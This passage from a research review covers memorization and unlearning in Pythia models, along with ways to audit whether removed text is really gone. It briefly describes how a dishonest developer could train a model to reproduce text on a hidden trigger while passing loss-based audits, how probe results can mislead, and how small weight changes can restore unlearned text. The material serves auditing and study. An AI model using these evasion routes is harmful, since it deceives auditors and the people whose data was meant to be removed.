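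The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect memorized text to share directions that the model already uses. Suppose that memorizing a passage requires changing the model's output by an amount d. Storing the passage in a new, separate direction adds d² to the sum of the squared weights. Spreading the change over k existing directions adds at most about 2d²/k, or a tenth as much when k is 20. In the paper's setting, training settles on the solution with the smallest sum of squares, so it does not store the passage separately.

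The proof covers a two-layer linear network with special starting weights, which is much simpler than a transformer. It shows why sharing could arise even when it doesn't help with the task, but not how much sharing occurs in a model like Pythia.

### Reserving neurons during training

If ordinary training mixes memorized and general knowledge, a developer could try to separate them from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first trained a model so that repeated stories updated only one group of MLP neurons and all other text updated only the rest. The model learned more slowly because the repeated stories could not update most of its neurons. Removing the reserved neurons also damaged the model, since the other neurons had come to depend on their output.

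Their solution, MemSinks, lets all text train a shared group of neurons and adds a pool of "sink" neurons that are active only some of the time:

1. Reserve some of the neurons in each MLP layer as sinks. In the small experiments, this was 30%.
2. Give each document an identifier, which determines the sinks that are active for it. In the small experiments, 30% of the pool was active at a time.
3. Activate the same sinks whenever the document appears again.
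4. After training, remove the whole pool.

The method relies on forgetting. Every document updates the shared neurons, so other text tends to overwrite the exact wording of a repeated passage before the passage appears again. Fewer documents update any given sink, so the wording lasts longer there. Once the sinks help predict the passage, each repetition also has less effect on the shared neurons. Because the sinks are often inactive, the rest of the model learns to work without them.

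With the sinks removed, the 344M model predicted unseen stories about as well as a normally trained model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so some memorization remained in the shared neurons.

The researchers also trained a 360M model on 1 billion tokens and a 1.7B model on 2 billion. Most of the text came from the web, but it also included 5,000 children's stories that were repeated during training. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on unseen ones. The models still predicted unseen stories at least as well as models trained on each story only once, so they kept some of the benefit of repetition.

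These runs used less than 1% as many tokens as Pythia's. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss rather than exact reproduction and did not try to extract the text by other means. The results show that the approach can work on realistic data, but not that it prevents extraction from a fully trained model.

MemSinks has several drawbacks. The developer trains some neurons and then discards them, and smaller models lose more general ability. The larger runs also stored an identifier beside every token, which doubles the number of entries in the data files. Most importantly, the developer must control training from the beginning, so nobody can apply the method to the existing Pythia models.

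The method also depends on correct identifiers. It still worked when up to 10% of them were wrong, but much less well at 50%. In the larger runs, each identifier was a hash, a number calculated from all the tokens in a document. Changing one token normally changes the hash, so two copies of a license with different dates would use different sinks. The Pile contains many such near-copies, so a run on similar data would need a way to group them.

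*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) assigns sinks by source instead, which could let a developer remove a single publisher's text. When sources shared more of their sinks, more memorized information leaked into the shared neurons. Giving each source more sinks made the model memorize more but barely affected how well the researchers could remove the memorized information.

### How separable is memorization in Pythia?

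BalancedSubnet's success does not refute the argument from shared weights, because both of its measures can miss problems. An edit can pass the exact-match test while most of the stored information remains, and perplexity is an average, so it can barely change even when the model loses rare facts. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, general-purpose components contributed to recall, which is further evidence that weights are shared.

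The experiments by Ghosal and colleagues don't show that every edit after training must fail, because the two methods they tested choose neurons using only the memorized text. BalancedSubnet also uses ordinary text, and this greatly reduced the damage in Pythia.

BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by only 0.5% on the small Wikipedia model, where the memorized text contained random changes, but by 5% and 17% on Pythia, where the text was natural. Memorized natural text may therefore be harder to remove without raising perplexity, although Pythia also differs from the Wikipedia model in size and training data.

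Some evidence from Pythia suggests the opposite. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) chose which attention heads to remove without using any memorized text. They looked for heads that the deduplicated 2.8B and 6.9B models could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia articles, then tested each reduced model on 20,000 sequences listed as memorized. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random.

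| Model | Heads removed | Sequences still reproduced | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, original | 0 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| 2.8B, chosen heads | 396 | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| 2.8B, random heads | 396 | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| 6.9B, original | 0 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| 6.9B, chosen heads | 374 | 3,500 | 6.73 |
| 6.9B, random heads | 374 | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Removing random attention heads stopped almost as much recitation as removing the chosen ones. Choosing the heads carefully mainly preserved the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text. Exact recall therefore seems to need more of the heads than ordinary prediction does, so removing some can disrupt recall with little harm to prediction. A different benchmark selected a different set of heads, but removing those also reduced recitation, so recall does not depend on one small group.

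Removing heads may harm the model more than these figures show. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested each reduced model only on the benchmark they had used to choose its heads, though on separate text. A head that does nothing for Wikipedia articles could still matter for computer code or another language. The starting count of 20,000 is also surprising, because some sequences from the public lists failed when Eichin and colleagues retested them. If some of the 20,000 already failed before the edit, the true reduction is smaller.

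The trade-off is starker for methods that retrain the model to forget chosen text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) compared five of these methods on Pythia 70M, using a small set of memorized texts such as software licenses. They measured how far the average log-probability of the memorized tokens fell.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Fall in log-probability | Perplexity on other text |
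|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 191 |
| Gradient ascent | Increase its loss on the text | 62.2 | 10,199 |
| Negative preference optimization | The same, with a more stable objective | 19.0 | 491 |
| Refusal tuning | Decline to answer | 1.05 | 241 |
| Representation misdirection | Change its internal response to the text | 0.02 | 285 |
| Probe-geometry alignment | Make memorized and similar unmemorized text look alike in one direction per layer | 3.25 | 216 |

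A fall of 3.25 means a typical memorized token became about 26 times less likely. Probe-geometry alignment, which Rupa and Andy introduced, achieved this with a 13% rise in perplexity, a smaller rise than any of the other methods caused. Gradient ascent went much further than removal requires, so stopping it earlier might have done less damage to the model. The result also comes from the smallest model in the original suite. The model may still be able to reproduce the text even though its probability is lower.

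## Checking whether removed text is really gone

After editing a model to remove a memorized passage, developers usually prompt it with the passage's opening and count the passage as gone if the model no longer writes the rest exactly. But the model may still hold most of the passage. One wrong token is enough for it to count as gone, and a slightly different prompt may lead the model to produce the correct token and continue.

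A better standard is a model trained on the same data without the passage. That model would still predict some tokens correctly because it has learned the language and many common phrases, so a successfully edited model should match its behavior instead of scoring zero. Retraining usually costs too much, so auditors rely on indirect checks. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

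| Check | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Repeats the prompt used for the removal | Recall from any other prompt |
| Other positions | Starts or ends the prompt elsewhere in the passage | Recall from reworded prompts |
| Altered prompts | Replaces words with similar ones | Text that is still unusually likely but never ranks first |
| Likelihood | Compares the loss with that on similar unseen text | Text that only an unrelated prompt brings out |
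| Internal probes | Trains a classifier on the model's internal vectors | Traces that the classifier cannot read |
| Recovery | Changes the weights slightly and tests again | Changes that the auditor did not try |

Anyone who can query a model can run the first three. The likelihood check also needs the model's probabilities, and the last two need its internal states or weights.

### Changing the prompt

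Huang and colleagues had found that recall depends on internal states that many different prompts can produce, so they tested whether changed prompts would bring back removed text. They used GPT-Neo 125M instead of a Pythia model and tried three removal methods: gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning of the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, and neuron pruning, which switches off 0.1% of the neurons.

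Each passage had a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation that the original model reproduced in full. The researchers made about 1,000 variants of each prompt. Some began later in the passage or ran further into it, and others replaced a word or a string of digits with something similar. The table shows the average number of tokens that matched before the first mistake, using the most successful variant for each passage.

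| Method | Original prompt | Changed position | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning was more reliable but sometimes failed. Given three lines of Shakespeare's first sonnet, the pruned model kept repeating a saying about travel. When the prompt included a few more lines, it reproduced the rest of the passage exactly.

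The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of changing the prompt, because it measures the best of 1,000 attempts against a single attempt. Prompts that run further into the passage also contain part of the answer. Running the same prompt variants on a model that had never trained on the passages would show how much of the increase comes from these two advantages. The advantages could explain some of the ten-token gain for pruning, but they are unlikely to explain why the model reproduced more than half of the passages in full after the other two edits.

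There is less evidence on how these methods affect general quality. Huang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the methods raise perplexity on other text, and they found that the pruned model often produced repetitive text when given the changed prompts. Pruning lowered token accuracy by 24.8 percentage points on the target passages and by 9.4 points on other memorized text. If the model originally predicted every target token correctly, it still predicted about three quarters of them after pruning, even though the average match in the table is only four tokens long.

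### Comparing likelihood with unseen text

Likelihood can reveal text that the model no longer writes but still finds unusually easy to predict. The unlearning benchmark MUSE includes such a check, which *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes. The auditor measures how well a membership inference attack separates the removed text from unseen text, then compares the result with that for a retrained model:

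privacy leakage = (AUC of edited model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

If the AUC is 0.60 for the edited model and 0.50 for the retrained one, the leakage is 0.2. The ideal is zero, and a large positive or negative value is a failure. If an edit makes the removed text much harder to predict than unseen text, an attacker could use that difference to work out what the developer removed.

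Studies have to state whether a positive value means too little removal or too much. *Label Smoothing* treats it as too little, while *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) treats it as too much. Either can be right, depending on whether the attack's score rises or falls with the loss.

Nobody has retrained Pythia without each passage that an auditor might want to check, but its training record helps auditors find text to compare with the removed passages. For the standard models, this text could come from the tenth of the Pile that they were not trained on, after auditors exclude any copies of text that was used in training. Like any control sequences, it should match the removed passages in source and predictability.

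A model's loss on the exact passage may not be enough to show whether the text is gone. In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) measured how loss changes across slightly altered versions of a text. The loss varied less for unlearned text than for retained or unrelated text, so unlearning can leave a recognizable pattern in the loss on these altered versions.

A likelihood check cannot replace prompt tests, because either can fail when the other passes. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves this with an example of each kind. In one, the model narrows each token to a small set of equally likely candidates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and ten candidates per token, the loss falls from 10.8 to 2.3, a strong sign of memorization, but the model's chance of reproducing a 32-token passage is only one in 10³².

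In the other example, the model responds to the passage as it would to unseen text but reproduces it when given an unrelated trigger. Che and colleagues showed that this can also happen in models with billions of parameters. The models reproduced the text word for word, but standard loss-based audits did not detect that it was memorized. Creating such a model requires control over its training, so the risk comes mainly from a dishonest developer or supplier. A developer who claims to have removed a text should therefore say which measure supports the claim.

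### Probing the model's internal states

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) used probes to tell memorized from unmemorized text and found that memorized sequences still showed some memorization when reworded with synonyms. Rupa and Andy, whose *Probe-Geometry Alignment* introduced one of the removal methods described earlier, asked whether different memorized passages share a signal that survives unlearning.

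A probe trained on one passage could succeed just by recognizing its words. Rupa and Andy therefore trained theirs on several memorized passages and tested it on another that it had not seen. They repeated this until every passage had been left out once. For each passage, they wrote a paraphrase that the model had not memorized, along with a second paraphrase to measure how easily a probe can separate texts for other reasons. The result is a gap between two accuracies:

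gap = accuracy on memorized text against paraphrases − accuracy on one set of paraphrases against another

In the last layer of Pythia 70M, with eight passages, the accuracies were 99.2% and 45.5%, so the gap was 0.537. The comparison across model sizes used the same seven passages for every model and averaged the gap over all layers.

| Pythia model | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 70M | 0.323 |
| 160M | 0.278 |
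| 410M | 0.334 |
| 1B | 0.274 |
| 70M with random weights | 0.188 |

The network with random weights in the last row cannot have memorized anything, yet it produces nearly three fifths of the trained model's gap. Its gap, however, is largest in the first layer and disappears by the last, while the trained model's gap peaks at 0.643 in the fourth. The deeper layers are therefore better evidence that the probe detects something learned in training.

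The test also used only seven passages, four of which are software licenses. Rupa and Andy report that the gaps lie five to eight standard deviations above the results with shuffled labels, but they calculated those standard deviations across layers, which does not show how much the gaps would change with other passages. One control, a paraphrase of a license, begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions", which is odd wording for a license. The probe may have learned to separate familiar wording from strange wording, and comparing two sets of paraphrases would not reveal this.

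A second experiment used real documents from the Pile for both groups. Rupa and Andy scored 4,000 documents and chose the 30 that Pythia 70M reproduced best, with 98% of tokens correct. For controls, they chose poorly reproduced documents from the same Pile sources, with 35% of tokens correct. The gap peaked at 0.413, and leaving out any one document barely changed it.

This pool is larger and is certain to be in the Pile, but 28 of the 30 documents are from GitHub and the experiment covers only the 70M model. The groups also differ in how predictable they are, so the probe may detect repetitive code instead of memorization. In a separate test that matched the vocabulary of memorized and control text, accuracy was only 59% to 73%. A better control would be code that the model predicts equally well but has never trained on, and Pythia's data order could help researchers find such code.

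### Trying to erase the probe's signal

Probe-geometry alignment trains the model to remove the difference that the probe reads. In each layer, the probe gives a direction ŵ, a vector of length 1. The method tries to minimize:

loss on ordinary text + λ × average of [ŵ · (h_memorized − h_control)]²

Here h is the model's internal vector at the last token, λ sets the penalty's strength, and the dot product measures how far apart the two texts are along the probe's direction. The penalty doesn't apply to differences in other directions, which may be why this method harms general prediction less than the other methods Rupa and Andy tested. They refit the probe every 25 steps because the direction moves as the model changes.

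After this training, a fresh probe on the last layer of Pythia 70M got every answer wrong. The two groups were still perfectly separable, since reversing the probe's answers would give 100% accuracy. An auditor who expects 50% accuracy from guessing might mistake 0% for proof of complete erasure, so Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the higher of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. By that measure, the last layer scored 0.929 before the edit and 1.000 after it.

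The four other methods they tested on this model left scores between 0.857 and 0.929. With seven memorized passages and seven controls, scores of 0.857, 0.929 and 1.000 correspond to 12, 13 and 14 correct answers. Shuffled labels also reach 0.929 in about one in 20 trials when an auditor takes the best score from layers two to six. This comparison therefore cannot rank the methods by how much of the signal they remove.

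A variant that averages the vectors over all tokens reduced a linear probe's score to about chance in the middle layers. Other kinds of classifier still scored up to 0.789 there, and the score returned to 0.929 in the last layer, so the variant made the signal harder to detect but did not remove it.

It is unclear whether the remaining signal means that the text can be extracted. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer without retraining, the gap in that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the text. Recall therefore barely depends on what the probe detects. In principle, a model could recognize a passage without being able to reproduce it, so a positive probe result justifies further tests but doesn't prove that the text can be extracted.

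A negative result also doesn't prove that the text is gone. Rupa and Andy used fine-tuning to plant a secret in Pythia 70M, and a probe trained on naturally memorized text failed to detect it. Auditors who test their methods only on planted text may get misleading results.

### Text that returns when the weights change

A model can stop reproducing a passage without any deliberate removal, then start again later. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) call memorization that seems forgotten but can return "latent" in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They studied Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. For Pythia, they tracked text from early in training through checkpoints from step 10,000 to 43,000. They focused on text that appeared once and was hard to compress, because private information is often like this.

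Researchers gave the model 32 tokens and compared the next 64 it generated with the original text using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Unlike the memorization score, this measure doesn't count everything after an inserted word as wrong.

The average distance showed no trend over time, and individual sequences moved closer to the original about as often as they moved away. The researchers conclude that memories stay stable in the weights while further training changes only whether they appear in the output. Because the model had not memorized most of the sequences, the flat average is weak evidence for this, and the sequences that returned are more informative.

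For the main experiment, the researchers selected sequences whose distance was above 50 at step 10,000 and fell below 10 within the next 10,000 steps. They then made 200 copies of the model from step 10,000, added a small random number (standard deviation 0.002) to every weight in each copy, and kept the continuation closest to the original. An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (2024), describes this noise as similar in size to the changes training makes.

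With noise, the earlier checkpoint came about as close to the selected text as the one at step 19,000. The same procedure failed on sequences the model had trained on but never memorized during the period, and on sequences it had not yet seen. The study presents these results as histograms and doesn't give a recovery rate or a count of the latent sequences.

Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model at each of four randomness settings did not reliably recover the text, but this doesn't prove that the text was deeply hidden. If each correct token had a 90% probability, a single sample would reproduce all 64 about 0.1% of the time, and 200 samples would succeed at least once in only about a fifth of cases. With greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, noise only has to move the correct token into first place wherever the model had narrowly preferred another.

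Latent sequences also had clearly lower loss than the other two groups. Duan, Khona and colleagues therefore propose loss as a diagnostic, which takes far less computation than testing 200 altered models. They call it highly accurate but give no threshold or error rate, and the loss would still need to be compared with that of equally predictable unseen text.

The model may have seen some of this text more than once. The published examples include an automatic message from an Ubuntu chat channel, a standard blog disclaimer and, in the 2024 version, a Creative Commons notice from a scientific journal. All three are stock wording that probably has many near-copies in the Pile. The researchers counted any match of at least 30 tokens as a repeat, but they searched only the period of training they studied. Huang and colleagues found that near-copies and templates accounted for most of the apparent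 single-exposure cases they examined, and these may explain some of the cases here too.

That would weaken the claim about single exposures, but not the warning about unlearning. A small change to the weights may bring back text that the model does not currently produce, whatever the text's origin. Che and colleagues cite studies in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public text restored passages that a model had supposedly unlearned. Rupa and Andy cite another study in which storing the weights with fewer bits was enough to reverse unlearning.

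Training on the removed text itself is a less informative test, since any model can learn a text that way. In a toy model, Rupa and Andy restored an erased secret in one to three training steps. The unedited model, which already knew the secret, is listed as needing two, so the counts are too coarse to rank the edits. When they trained the edited model on other text for 50 steps, the secret did not return. If an edited model relearns the removed text much faster than a model that never knew it, some of the information probably survived.

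### What an audit can establish

Before testing the model, an auditor can use Pythia's public training data to list the text it should no longer reproduce. The auditor can find every copy and near-copy, draw a random sample, and report the share that the model still reproduces. If the model reproduces none of 300 randomly chosen passages, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1%, 95% of such samples would include at least one reproduced passage.

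Even a low extraction rate can leave a lot of text. The standard 12B model memorized about 2.4 million sequences, so an edit that left 1% of them extractable would leave about 24,000. A rate is also of little use to one person who has asked for their own data to be removed. Handling that request requires every available check on every copy of the text, including checks with prompts and passages that the developer did not use to make the edit.

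How strict the audit should be depends on what access people have to the model. Users of an online service can change their prompts but not the weights, so the main privacy risk is that they extract the text by varying prompts and sampling repeatedly. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, so the developer should also test whether the removed text can be recovered after the weights change. In copyright cases, extraction rates are the most direct evidence of what a model outputs. Internal traces of the text may matter more if a court asks whether the model itself contains a copy, but detecting a trace with a probe does not show that the model holds the full wording.

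Outsiders can show that a closed model has memorized a passage by getting it to reproduce the text, but they cannot show that it has not memorized a passage. Without the training data, they do not know which passages to test or what share of those passages a few successes represent. They also cannot easily tell whether the developer removed a passage from the weights or only filters it from the output. To verify removal, an auditor would need the developer to provide the relevant training records and the model's weights.
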